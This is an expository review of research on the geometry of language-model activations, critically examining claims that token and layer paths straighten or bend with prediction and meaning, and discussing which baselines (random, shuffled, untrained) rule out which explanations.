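The best multiple of the last step for predicting the next one is cos θ. At 112 degrees, this predicts a step backwards 37 per cent as long as the last one, which removes 14 per cent of the squared error. At 120 degrees, the best multiple removes 25 per cent. Straightening from 120 to 112 degrees therefore makes the last step a less useful linear predictor of the next one. A predictor that uses a longer history or a learned matrix might do better, but the turning angle alone is not enough to tell.

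Using more widely spaced tokens would help to detect a persistent direction. If we keep only every tenth token in the toy model with a ratio of 0.67, the angle falls to about 97 degrees, and with wider spacing it approaches 90 degrees without going below it. A path with a persistent direction would have angles below 90 degrees once the spacing was wide enough.

### What each baseline removes

Random vectors are the simplest baseline, but almost any network's activations will differ from them in many ways. Other baselines preserve more properties of the activations, so they rule out more specific explanations. One such baseline matches the activations' spectrum, which is the list of variances along their principal directions.

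| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points or steps | Number of dimensions, sometimes step lengths | All other structure | Almost any property of the text or network |
| Random vectors with a matched spectrum | Variance along each principal direction | The link between vectors and words | Any regular relation between words and vectors |
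| Stored vectors in random order | The vectors themselves | Their order | Anything that neighbouring tokens share |
| Shuffled tokens, run through the model again | The words and their frequencies | Word order | Grammar, meaning, or the strangeness of shuffled text |
| Untrained weights | The text and the architecture | Everything learned | Anything learned, including simple word statistics |

Shuffling the tokens before running the model differs from shuffling the stored vectors, because the model computes new vectors when each token has different tokens before it. The reduced straightening in Gemma-2-27B was measured on shuffled text, so the 120-degree rule does not necessarily apply to it.

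Hosseini and Fedorenko ran 8,408 sentences through a trained GPT-2 XL and, as a control, an untrained one. The average angle along the token paths dropped by about 8 degrees from the first layer in the trained network but hardly changed in the untrained one. Models from the OPT and Pythia families straightened paths only after training, as did RWKV, which processes text recurrently. The architecture alone therefore does not explain straightening. But the comparison doesn't show whether training taught the networks to extrapolate or only increased the share of slowly changing content, as in the toy model.

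Even an untrained transformer has structure, and some interpretability methods give plausible results on one. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for a recognisable concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

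A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled entry based on texts that activated it. The researchers scored each explanation by having a language model use it to judge whether the highlighted tokens in other examples had activated the entry. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored lower in small models. Scores were near chance in a further control that gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred.

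That control suggests that the scores come from entries that respond to particular words. A given word still starts from the same vector every time in a random network, so an entry can respond reliably to that word and be easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random ones. They conclude that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, though they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

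The study used two kinds of untrained network. One had the weights that Pythia had before training, and the other had new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. On several measures, the networks with matched weights resembled the trained ones more closely. The choice would matter especially for κ, because a network with its original starting weights may take steps of a different size. Matching the weights reduces this problem, but researchers should still compare the step lengths.

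### Random steps as a baseline for layer paths

Di Sipio and colleagues compare transformers with general relativity, in which mass curves spacetime and so bends the path of light. In their analogy, context bends a token's path through the layers. To test whether the bends could be chance, they kept the length of every step in a measured layer path and replaced its direction with a random one, 1,000 times per path. They counted "flat" angles below 80 degrees and "sharp" angles above 100, and also computed the length-to-chord ratio R. These are some of their results for the 100 words they followed:

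| Model | Angles measured | Flat | Sharp | Mean R | Mean R, random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 500 | 193 | 0 | 3.73 | 2.28 |
| BERT, base | 1,100 | 25 | 20 | 5.29 | 3.42 |
| DeBERTa, base | 1,100 | 21 | 236 | 2.71 | 2.63 |
| BERT, large | 2,300 | 527 | 106 | 10.07 | 4.72 |

For these four models, the random paths had almost no flat or sharp angles, so the real paths are clearly not made of independent steps in uniformly random directions. The statistical test doesn't show whether the real paths are curved, because it adds flat and sharp angles together, and a perfectly straight path would pass with the highest possible count. In DistilRoBERTa, every angle outside the normal range was flat, so its high R must come at least partly from steps several layers apart that cancel each other, not from sharp turns between neighbouring layers.

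The result for R does not hold for every model either. In the small version of DeBERTaV3, R was 0.10 below the random value (p = 1.00), although the study's text gives all p-values as below 0.005.

Random steps are a reasonable null for layer paths in principle, but this version draws their directions uniformly from the whole space. It therefore does not account for anisotropy, the tendency of activations to vary much more in some directions than in others, although Di Sipio and colleagues write that it does. If the steps mostly lie in fewer dimensions, the angles between them scatter more widely around 90 degrees, and the standard deviation of the cosine is about one over the square root of the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions.

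By this estimate, random steps with about 140 effective dimensions would produce as many unusual angles as base BERT, and steps with about 40 would produce as many as large BERT. But uneven variance alone should produce flat and sharp angles in equal numbers, so it could explain the counts in base BERT (25 and 20) but not those in large BERT (527 and 106).

Normalisation is another difficulty because it can raise R above the null even when context and training contribute nothing. BERT and its relatives apply LayerNorm to the running vector itself after each block, which keeps the vector at a fixed distance from the origin, apart from the learned scale and shift. Random steps have no such limit and drift farther away. A path of 24 steps on a sphere, each half as long as the radius, has a length of 12 radii and a chord of at most 2, so R is at least 6. Unconstrained random steps of equal length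 give an R of about 4.9.

A better null would combine one word's step at a given layer with another word's step at the next layer. This would preserve each layer's typical directions and step lengths, and break only the connection between successive steps of the same word. Supporting the claim that training produces the bends would also require a comparison with paths in an untrained copy of the model.

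Di Sipio and colleagues also compared a word's path in different contexts, in an experiment modelled on the 1919 eclipse measurements of starlight bending near the sun. They followed "bank" in "They went to the river bank yesterday", then removed either "river" or "yesterday". Across 50 such sets of sentences in BERT, removing the word that settles the meaning, such as "river", changed the path more than removing a control word, such as "yesterday". The difference appeared in the vectors' positions, their final directions and the bends in the path.

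This shows that the path depends on context, as a transformer's design would suggest. It is weaker evidence that meaning bends the path, because word position can also change. In the example, removing "river" moves "bank" one place earlier, and BERT adds a different position vector at each place. Removing "yesterday", which comes after "bank", leaves the position of "bank" unchanged. Replacing "river" with a neutral word that has the same number of tokens would avoid this confound.

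### Concepts that look perpendicular by default

The same question about baselines arose in a dispute over how models arrange categories such as animals, mammals and birds. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma-2B, one for each vocabulary token. They estimated a vector for each concept from the tokens that belong to it. Their theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Moving along the animal direction should then make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. The theory also predicts that the vectors for alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a polytope, in the simplest case a simplex (a triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional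 equivalent).

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They repeated the analysis with emotion words and with categories of unrelated objects. In their plots, sadness and joy looked perpendicular even though they are opposites, and the nonsense categories had the same right angles and simplices as the animals. Random, untrained unembedding vectors produced these patterns too.

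Any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron (a simplex with four vertices), and four estimated vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost never lie in one plane. We therefore learn almost nothing about the concepts from finding that their vectors form a simplex.

The right angles depend on whitening, a transformation that gives the cloud of all unembedding vectors equal variance in every direction. Park and colleagues use it to obtain the causal inner product. If there were no more tokens than dimensions, whitening would make the vectors of different tokens practically perpendicular, whatever the tokens meant. We can then take any m tokens as a parent concept, any k of them as a child concept, and use the average of each set as its vector. For token vectors of length 1, this gives

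parent · parent = 1/m

parent · child = 1/m

parent · (child − parent) = 0

The predicted right angle therefore appears for any made-up hierarchy, because the child's tokens are also the parent's tokens. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.02 in magnitude.

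Kiho Park, the first author of the original study, replied that the first version lacked sufficient baselines and that a revised version added them. One of these baselines replaced each concept's true parent with a random concept, and the cosine between parent and child-minus-parent moved far from zero. This is expected, because subtracting one vector from a perpendicular vector of equal length gives a difference whose cosine with the subtracted vector is −0.71. High dimensionality alone therefore does not produce the hierarchical pattern, which also requires the sets of tokens to overlap.

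Another baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which removes meaning but preserves the overlap. The right angles remained, as in the derivation above. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from a separate random 70 per cent of its tokens, so the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The right angles now remained only for the real vectors, while the shuffled ones had cosines around −0.2. The idealised model with perpendicular tokens gives a cosine of about −0.24 when the child has half as many tokens as the parent.

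The comparison with shuffled vectors is good evidence that the results are not trivial. The real concept vectors matched words that the researchers had left out of the estimate, while those from shuffled vectors did not. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird had similar vectors in the real data and nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. So the concept vectors capture something that the words in a category share, even though the original plots could not show it.

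In the reply, Park used the critics' word lists to recalculate the cosine between the sadness and joy vectors and found 0.22. The vectors are therefore nearly perpendicular and slightly aligned, not opposite. This may be reasonable for two emotions, but it means the joy vector is not the reverse of the sadness vector.

Park and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding the direction from plant to animal at the final layer. This changed the difference between the logits of animal and plant words by 5.13 on average, and the difference between reptile and mammal words by only −0.06. At that layer, the change is the inner product of the added vector and the difference between two token vectors, regardless of the text. The intervention therefore measures the same geometry in another way and isn't independent evidence about how the model works. The changes for reptile and mammal words also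 had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, and a shift of that size changes the odds between two words by a factor of more than three.

Even if the hierarchical structure is real, it may come from word co-occurrence, a much simpler source than a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, tend to occur near each other in text. "Tree", for example, occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". They proved that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in WordNet and falls steadily as that distance grows, the main directions of variation in the word vectors separate broad categories first and finer ones later. In a small tree of organisms, one direction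 separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word from co-occurrence and has no transformer layers. The unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B showed a similar pattern. Comparisons with shuffled vectors or untrained networks cannot show whether word statistics alone explain the pattern, because both baselines remove those statistics along with everything else the model has learned. A simple model trained on the same word statistics is a stricter baseline for claims about how a transformer processes hierarchies.

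## Curvature along a sentence and the prediction of the next token

Hosseini and Fedorenko's straightening hypothesis is that training on next-word prediction leads models to straighten token paths because straight paths make the next token easier to predict. If a model can estimate where the next token's vector will lie at a middle layer, later layers can turn that position into a word. The estimate is easiest when the path is straight, since the model then only has to repeat the last step.

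If the hypothesis is right, curvature should fall, straighter paths should go with better predictions, and bending a path while leaving everything else alone should make predictions worse. The fall in curvature is well established in GPT-style models. Straighter paths go with better predictions in some tasks but not in others, and the experiments that bend paths also change other things.

### Straighter paths in GPT-2 and in BERT

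In GPT-2 XL, the average turning angle falls from about 120 degrees in the input layer to about 112 in the middle layers, then rises again towards the output. Hosseini and Fedorenko attribute the rise to the need to convert the representation back into words. Their plots for other models cover a similar range, about 110 to 124 degrees. "Straight" is a relative term here, because all of these averages are far above 60 degrees, the angle below which repeating the last step is a better prediction than assuming no movement.

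Across five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, the fall in curvature grew roughly with the logarithm of model size. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on four amounts of text. Paths hardly straightened after 1 million tokens and straightened clearly after 100 million, but training on 1 billion did not reduce curvature further relative to the first layer. They suggest that straightening explains why larger and better-trained models predict better. But size and training data improve almost everything a language model does, so any property that develops with training would show a similar trend.

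In what they call perhaps the most direct test of the hypothesis, they compared human sentences with the model's own writing. They gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and let it add seven more, always choosing the most probable next token. From about layer 7 on, the model's sentences followed straighter paths than the human ones, and the gap was widest near layer 20.

Their example shows why this result is hard to interpret. After "He is a", the human text continues "young pup and will learn over", while the model writes "very good player, he is a". The model's words are more common, and they repeat the opening. The result also held when the model sampled from its 20 most probable tokens, but that procedure also tends to produce common wording. A fairer comparison would match the two sets of sentences for word frequency and repetition.

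Hosseini and Fedorenko correlated each sentence's average curvature with its average surprisal, which they calculated from counts of three-word sequences instead of GPT-2's probabilities. The correlation rose through the early layers and peaked at roughly 0.2 near layer 20. Curvature correlated more weakly with average word frequency, so frequency alone does not explain the link between curvature and surprisal.

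BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Hosseini and Fedorenko note on their conference poster that BERT does not show the same straightening pattern as the GPT-style models. However, the supplement to their paper shows that curvature does fall in BERT's later layers and correlates with surprisal there. BERT's paths therefore also straighten, but in different layers from those of the GPT-style models. This means that extrapolating to the next token can't be the only reason for straightening.

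Another experiment suggests that attention causes the straightening. Hosseini and Fedorenko disabled parts of GPT-2 XL, one layer at a time, by replacing their weights so that those parts passed information on unchanged. Paths straightened less when they disabled attention in an early layer, but disabling the feed-forward block made little difference. This fits the toy model of a wandering path, in which slowly changing content shared by neighbouring tokens lowers the average angle without giving the path a lasting direction.

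Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge this alternative. They suggest training models on artificial data in which the useful context is sometimes short and sometimes long. If paths straighten even when only short contexts matter, slowly changing content would be a less likely explanation. They also say they have not tested the hypothesis causally, which would require changing curvature alone and then measuring the model's predictions.

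### Whether the next vector lies near the line

In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Elan Barenholtz fitted a line through the vectors of the three preceding words at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2, extended it by one step, and measured the distance from that point to the current word's actual vector. If the model predicted words by continuing this line, words with larger distances should have higher surprisal. Over ten stories totaling about 10,000 words, the correlation between this distance and the model's surprisal was only 0.044. Two Pythia models gave almost the same value.

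The exceptions make linguistic sense. Words such as "and", "as" and "that" were often easy to predict but far from the line, perhaps because they open a new phrase. Rarer words that fitted a story's theme, such as "ocean" and "manor", were often surprising but close to the line. This is evidence against simple extrapolation at that layer, although a model could extrapolate in a more complicated way, such as by using a longer stretch of the path.

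Barenholtz also measured how well the fitted line's direction matched the next step, using the absolute value of the cosine. The average was 0.44, compared with 0.029 for random directions, and he interprets this as local continuity. But random directions are the wrong baseline for a token path, because the fitted line and the next step share a point. With three points, the line runs in the direction x₃ − x₁, and the next step is x₄ − x₃. Since x₃ appears in both with opposite signs, the cosine for unrelated points is about −1/2, as it is for two consecutive steps. Taking the absolute value hides this reversal and gives 0.5. For a line through five points, the same calculation gives 0.45, and the measured value was 0.39. Both measured values are slightly below what unrelated points would produce, so the path is probably turning back instead of continuing. Reporting signed cosines would settle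 the question.

### Learning a grid of words from context

Hosseini and colleagues asked whether paths also straighten while a model learns something new from its prompt. In 600 narrative passages, the kind of straightening that shuffling weakens was strongest in layers 15 to 25 of the 46 in Gemma-2-27B. They then used these middle layers to study artificial tasks.

In the main task, the researchers placed 36 common words at random on a 6-by-6 grid and took a random walk across it, moving at each step to a neighbouring word. A prompt looked like a meaningless list, such as "apple, bird, milk, house", and the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the walk. The researchers inserted new five-word walks either within the first 64 tokens or near the end of a prompt of up to 1,024 tokens, and measured the path over these test walks.

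Late in the prompt, Gemma gave higher logits to neighbours than to other words, and the test walks followed straighter paths. Straightening was 0.75 standard deviations greater in long contexts than in short ones. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen long-context walk would be straighter than a randomly chosen short-context one about 70 per cent of the time. Straightening did not change when the model had already seen the test walk once, which suggests that the effect does not depend on copying.

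A harder version had 16 grid positions with four related words each, and each visit to a position showed one of its words at random. Straightening again increased with context, by 1.16 standard deviations. It also increased by 0.6 standard deviations for pairs of words that belonged to neighbouring positions but had never followed each other in the prompt. Gemma had therefore learned something about the hidden grid beyond a list of word pairs.

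Extrapolation does not explain why the model predicts well in these tasks. Away from the edges, a random walk is equally likely to go straight on, turn left, turn right or go back, so the direction of the last step does not help predict the next one. A model that always continued the line would be right one time in four.

Straightening in this task may be a by-product of learning which words are neighbours. If the word vectors formed a flat copy of the 6-by-6 grid, a random walk on it would turn by about 97 degrees on average, well below the 120 degrees for unrelated points. (The average would be 90 on an endless grid, but a walk turns back more often at the edges.) The supplementary plots by Hosseini and colleagues fit this explanation, since the average vectors of the words in the middle and late layers increasingly form a grid as the context grows.

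The paper also reports that straightening correlated at 0.87 with the difference between the logits of neighbours and non-neighbours, and at 0.99 with the logits of neighbours alone. Each correlation is based on only five points, the averages at five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. With five points, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the correlation of 0.87 falls just short.

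The correlation of 0.99 is significant, but straightening and the neighbours' logits both rise with context length, and two rising series tend to correlate strongly. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a correlation of 0.93 with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. Comparing different walks at the same context length would be more informative, because it would show whether the model predicts the straighter ones better.

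Hosseini and colleagues report that Menger curvature differs by 1.39 standard deviations between long and short contexts, almost twice the difference for the turning angle. When every step has unit length, Menger curvature is the turning angle on another scale, so the two effects should be nearly equal. Hosseini and colleagues do not explain the gap.

### Correct answers without straighter paths

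Few-shot prompts gave a different result. In one task, the prompt listed eight countries with their capitals as questions and answers, and Gemma had to complete a ninth pair. Hosseini and colleagues measured straightening separately over the question ("Latvia"), the formatting before the answer, and the answer ("Riga").

With more examples, the path over the formatting became steadily straighter. The path over the question became much less straight after the first example and then hardly changed. The number of examples made no significant difference to the path over the answer, where the model has to apply the rule. Other tasks, such as counting the colours in a list of colours and animals, showed a similar contrast between the formatting and the answer.

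The contrast was even clearer for riddles with five possible answers. When eight solved riddles preceded the question, the path over the list of choices was 1.8 standard deviations straighter than without them, but the path over the answer was 1.0 standard deviations less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses context in several ways, only some of which straighten the path.

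The few-shot analysis included only prompts that Gemma answered correctly. The results therefore show that the model can succeed without straightening the answer, but not whether straightness differs between right and wrong answers. The answers are also short, so one like "Riga" provides very few turning angles, and those depend partly on the formatting tokens around it.

### Curvature and uncertainty about the next token

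King and colleagues measured curvature at individual tokens rather than over whole sentences. They averaged the three most recent turning angles, which involve the vectors of the current token and the four before it, and used this average to predict entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. If the model extrapolates the path, entropy should be higher when the path bends sharply.

King and colleagues found the expected relation between curvature and entropy in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, but the correlation peaked at only about 0.15. They point out that they reduced a vector with thousands of entries to one number, and that many other things affect entropy. The location of the peak is more encouraging for the hypothesis, because curvature predicted entropy best around the layers where paths were straightest, near layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Vector length and the distance between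 vectors did worse there but became more informative in later layers.

Word frequency could produce such a correlation, because the model's predictions about what follows differ between common and rare words. King and colleagues therefore compared two regressions. One predicted entropy from the token's unigram probability (its probability regardless of context), and the other added curvature. They estimated the unigram probabilities from 1,000 short texts that the model generated. The second regression's improvement over the first measures how much curvature helps predict entropy beyond frequency.

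This control covers the frequency of one token, although the curvature measure depends on five, and it does not cover the token's position in the sentence. He and colleagues found that sentence boundaries explained additional variation in Qwen3-4B's geometry after accounting for processing demands such as keeping track of unfinished grammatical relations. Boundaries explained considerably less additional variation in next-token surprisal. Token paths can therefore change at a sentence boundary for reasons largely unrelated to how predictable the next word is.

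Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, and King and colleagues examined six of these stages to see when the relation between curvature and entropy appears. Up to 0.07 per cent of the training run, paths were about equally bent in all layers and curvature hardly predicted entropy. By 0.7 per cent, or roughly 2 billion tokens, paths had straightened in the early and middle layers, and the correlation with entropy had risen sharply. The architecture alone therefore can't explain the relation. The results are weaker evidence that straightening causes the change in entropy, because the model learns much else about language over the same period.

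### Pushing a vector along the path

To test for a causal effect, King and colleagues pushed each token's vector in 300 different ways, each time by a fifth of a step, at layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of Pythia. They then correlated the resulting changes in curvature with the changes in entropy. The pushes came in five kinds, which differed only in the directions they could take:

| Allowed directions | Did curvature and entropy change together? |
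|---|---|
| Any direction | No |
| A random plane | No |
| The two directions in which activations vary most across texts | No |
| The two main directions of the steps in the same text | Yes |
| The plane of the two most recent steps | Yes, most strongly |

King and colleagues conclude that entropy depends selectively on curvature along the path. Their most useful control is the third kind of push, which shows that pushing a vector along two directions the model uses heavily is not enough to link curvature and entropy.

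But a push along the path also changes what the vector contains. Call the vectors of the last three tokens x₁, x₂ and x₃, with x₃ the current one. The push moves only x₃, so it changes only the angle between the steps x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. For a small push, what counts is its component in one particular direction, which lies in the plane of the two steps and is perpendicular to the second. If the steps have equal length and the angle between them is 112 degrees, the direction that increases the angle is

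x₁ − 0.63x₂ − 0.37x₃

Bending the path more sharply therefore means adding to x₃ some of the vector from two tokens back and removing some of the previous and current vectors. The model might become less certain simply because x₃ holds less information about the current word. This would produce the observed correlation even if no part of the network responded to the bend.

Random pushes would also produce a correlation close to zero even if curvature did affect entropy, so their failure is weak evidence against an effect. GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 entries, so typically only about one fortieth of a random push points in the direction that changes the angle. With steps of equal length, a random push changes the angle by about 0.3 degrees, compared with up to 11 degrees for a push in the plane of the steps. The rest of the random push can affect entropy in other ways and hide the effect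 of this small change.

King and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by weighting some pushes more than others, so that the curvature changes were similar in size for all five kinds. This corrects for the smaller changes in curvature but does not remove the other effects of a random push.

A better test would add the same vector to all five tokens in the curvature measure. This would change the current token's vector as much as before but leave every turning angle unchanged. If entropy still rose, curvature could not be the cause. Another test would move x₂ instead of x₃, which changes the same angle without changing the current token's vector. If curvature itself matters, entropy should still change with the angle.

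In Pythia's late layers, however, pushes in the plane of the steps had the opposite effect, and sharper bends went with lower entropy. King and colleagues checked how much each push changed the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The ranking stayed largely intact in the middle layers, but pushes along the path disrupted it in the late layers. They therefore interpret the late-layer result as general damage to the prediction rather than a real reversal. This interpretation is reasonable, and it also shows that a push can change entropy for reasons other than curvature.

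### Training models to keep their paths straight

Training can also change curvature. King and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens with an added penalty on the average turning angle at layers 7 and 8. For comparison, they trained a second group with the opposite penalty, which encouraged bends, and a third with no penalty. Each group had three models with different random starting points.

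The penalties changed curvature as intended. Models with straighter paths had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, and models with more curved paths had higher entropy on two of them. King and colleagues measured these effects only on sentences where both penalties had moved curvature in the intended direction, so the results are not averages over all the text.

The validation loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token in new text, was about the same for all three groups. This matters more for the straightening hypothesis than the small changes in entropy, which reflect how confident the models were. If straight paths help a model predict, the loss should have been lower the straighter a model's paths were. Penalising curvature at other layers increased the loss.

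The training experiment supports the claim that a penalty on curvature can make a model slightly more certain. This is narrower than the claim in King and colleagues' plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, which presents their findings as support for the idea that prediction works by straightening. The models were small, so the effect on prediction might be larger in bigger models.

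Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, report much larger benefits from a related penalty. They start from what they call the geodesic hypothesis (a geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a surface). It holds that token paths would be straight over short stretches if the model made no errors, and that sideways deviations are noise. During fine-tuning, they pick three tokens at random from each text, in order but not necessarily next to each other, and add a penalty on the turning angle between their last-layer vectors:

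total loss = next-token loss + λ(1 − cos θ)

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the best results usually came from values between 0.01 and 0.08. One task was to translate English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. With the penalty, Llama 3 models trained on one sixteenth of the examples matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on all of them. They went through the smaller set sixteen times as often, so the penalty reduced the data needed but not the computation. It also improved accuracy on other datasets, including mathematics problems and database queries.

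*Semantic Step Prediction* builds on this work and describes the sixteenfold reduction in data as a result across multiple model families. Huang and colleagues tested several families only with full datasets. Their experiments with less data used one dataset and three sizes of Llama 3.

Huang and colleagues also measured how far ordinary paths are from straight. Without the penalty, 1 − cos θ was about 1.4 after fine-tuning, an angle of about 114 degrees. This is close to 1.5, the value for unrelated points. Huang and colleagues compare it to Brownian motion, the random drift of a particle in a fluid, but the steps of Brownian motion are independent and would give 1.0.

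With λ at 0.08, the value fell to 0.6, or about 66 degrees. Accuracy was highest at a λ of 0.02, where the paths were less straight, although the difference was small. A small penalty on curvature therefore seems to help fine-tuning, perhaps because it makes the model less likely to memorise a small dataset. This does not show that ordinary language models predict by extrapolation, because the penalty acts on the last layer, where GPT-2's paths bend more again, and the models without it already made predictions with paths almost as bent as those through unrelated points.

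## Curvature across layers and the meaning of a prompt

A bend in a layer path reflects the difference between what two successive layers did to the same word, so layer paths seem a better place than token paths to look for the processing of meaning. In *Curved Inference*, Manson reports that emotional, moral or otherwise charged wording bends the layer paths of two small models, and that stronger wording has a larger effect in one of them. His measurements show that κ changes when the words change, but they are much weaker evidence that it tracks meaning, because the average κ hardly changes and differences in step length could produce several of the patterns he describes.

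### Why a change of meaning might bend the path

If charged wording changes the prediction after a token, it must have changed that token's embedding or something that a layer added to it. For example, if an instruction about practising a speech ends with the word "desperately", the early layers might mostly process the word by itself, and later layers might add what it implies once attention has brought in the rest of the sentence. If the early and late additions point in different directions, the token's path through the layers turns at the layers where the context takes effect.

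If this picture is right, κ might reveal charged content that nobody had thought to look for, because it needs no labelled examples. A linear probe does need them, since it is a simple classifier trained to read a particular property from activations.

The weak point is the assumption that a changed path bends more sharply. In an appendix, Manson offers a criterion that would justify this assumption. It compares each step of the shifted prompt's path with the same step of the neutral prompt's path. He argues that if the difference between the two steps is not parallel to the neutral step, the shifted path must bend at that layer.

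A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose both steps of the neutral path are (1, 0) and both steps of the shifted path are (1, 1). The difference between the steps, (0, 1), is perpendicular to the neutral step, but the shifted path is still straight and only runs in a different direction.

Manson's converse claim, that all curvature vanishes if the differences are parallel to the neutral steps at every layer, is also false. For example, if the neutral steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the shifted steps are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the differences are parallel to the neutral steps, but both paths turn by 90 degrees. The converse holds only if the neutral path is straight, because the criterion compares matching steps of two paths, while curvature depends on consecutive steps of one path. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether charged wording bends a path.

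### Twenty sets of matched prompts

Manson varies "semantic concern", his term for aspects of meaning such as emotional tone, moral framing or identity. He wrote 20 sets of short prompts in seven domains: emotional, moral, perspective, logical, identity, environmental and nonsense. Each set has a neutral prompt and four shifted versions (moderately and strongly positive, and moderately and strongly negative), for a total of 100 prompts. He ran them through Gemma3-1b, which has 26 layers, and LLaMA3.2-3b, which has 28.

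One neutral prompt is "When managing the water table, measure regularly." Its strongly negative version ends with "prevent decimation" instead. Another set changes only the last word of an instruction to practise a delivery, from "repeatedly" to "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" or "passionately".

The second set is better matched because all five words are adverbs. In the first set, a noun replaces an adverb, the verb also changes, and "decimation" is much rarer than "regularly".

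For each token and layer, Manson subtracted the neutral prompt's κ from the shifted prompt's κ and drew the differences as heatmaps. The heatmaps are almost blank up to the charged word and show colour from there on. Manson takes this pattern as visual confirmation that semantic pressure bends the path, but any replacement word, even a neutral one, would produce it. A decoder-only model computes each token's vector from that token and the earlier ones, so the two prompts have exactly the same vectors and κ before the first changed word.

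In both examples the change also comes at the end, so the only unchanged token after it is the full stop. The comparison is therefore mostly between the layer paths of two different words, such as "repeatedly" and "desperately". These paths start from different embeddings and would differ even without context. To test whether the prompt's meaning bends a path, one could put the charged word early and measure κ on later words that both prompts share.

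### A rise of less than 1 per cent

The average κ for each version, over all 20 sets, was as follows:

| Version | LLaMA, mean κ | Change from neutral | Gemma, mean κ (× 10⁻⁵) | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0743 | | 3.72 | |
| Moderately negative | 0.0745 | +0.2% | 3.66 | −1.6% |
| Strongly negative | 0.0750 | +0.9% | 3.77 | +1.3% |
| Moderately positive | 0.0745 | +0.3% | 3.72 | 0.0% |
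| Strongly positive | 0.0748 | +0.7% | 3.70 | −0.5% |

In LLaMA, the averages for all four shifted versions are above neutral, and the strong versions are above the moderate ones, as Manson predicts. He writes that charged prompts raise curvature in both models, but in Gemma two of the four averages are below neutral and one equals it.

The LLaMA differences are tiny, but the averages probably understate the effect because they include the tokens before the charged word, where κ cannot change. If κ can change at only a third of the tokens, an overall rise of 0.9 per cent means a rise of about 2.7 per cent at those tokens. The table of averages gives no margin of error, so we can't tell whether that rise is large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts.

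The size of the sharpest bend did not follow the predicted order. In LLaMA, the average maximum κ rose by 1.4 per cent for moderately positive prompts but by only 0.5 per cent for strongly positive ones. Its average location was between layers 2.9 and 3.1 for every version of the prompt, including the neutral one. A sharp bend near layer 3 is therefore normal for this model and gives little information about the prompt.

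Manson's statistical tests use a different quantity, the mean absolute difference between a shifted prompt and its neutral version. They ask whether this difference is larger for strong shifts than for moderate ones:

| Model | Measure | Polarity | Moderate shift | Strong shift | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | κ | Positive | 0.0063 | 0.0085 | 0.006 |
| LLaMA | κ | Negative | 0.0067 | 0.0072 | 0.265 |
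| LLaMA | Step length | Positive | 7.38 | 11.1 | 0.016 |
| LLaMA | Step length | Negative | 8.03 | 8.73 | 0.342 |
| Gemma | κ | Positive | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.127 |
| Gemma | κ | Negative | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.366 |
| Gemma | Step length | Positive | 3,680 | 4,520 | 0.152 |
| Gemma | Step length | Negative | 4,760 | 4,990 | 0.389 |

Two of the eight tests give p-values below 0.05, both for positive prompts in LLaMA. If strength made no difference and the tests were independent, two or more would fall below 0.05 about 6 per cent of the time. But κ and step length come from the same steps of the same prompts, so the two significant results are closer to one finding than to two. If the κ and step-length tests always agreed, the probability of two or more significant results would be about 19 per cent.

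Manson also chose some parts of the method after looking at results. He recorded attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and kept the residual stream because he saw a consistent signal only there. He replaced his early UMAP and spline-based calculations with the three-point formula. There are good reasons for these changes, but p-values computed on the same prompts do not account for them.

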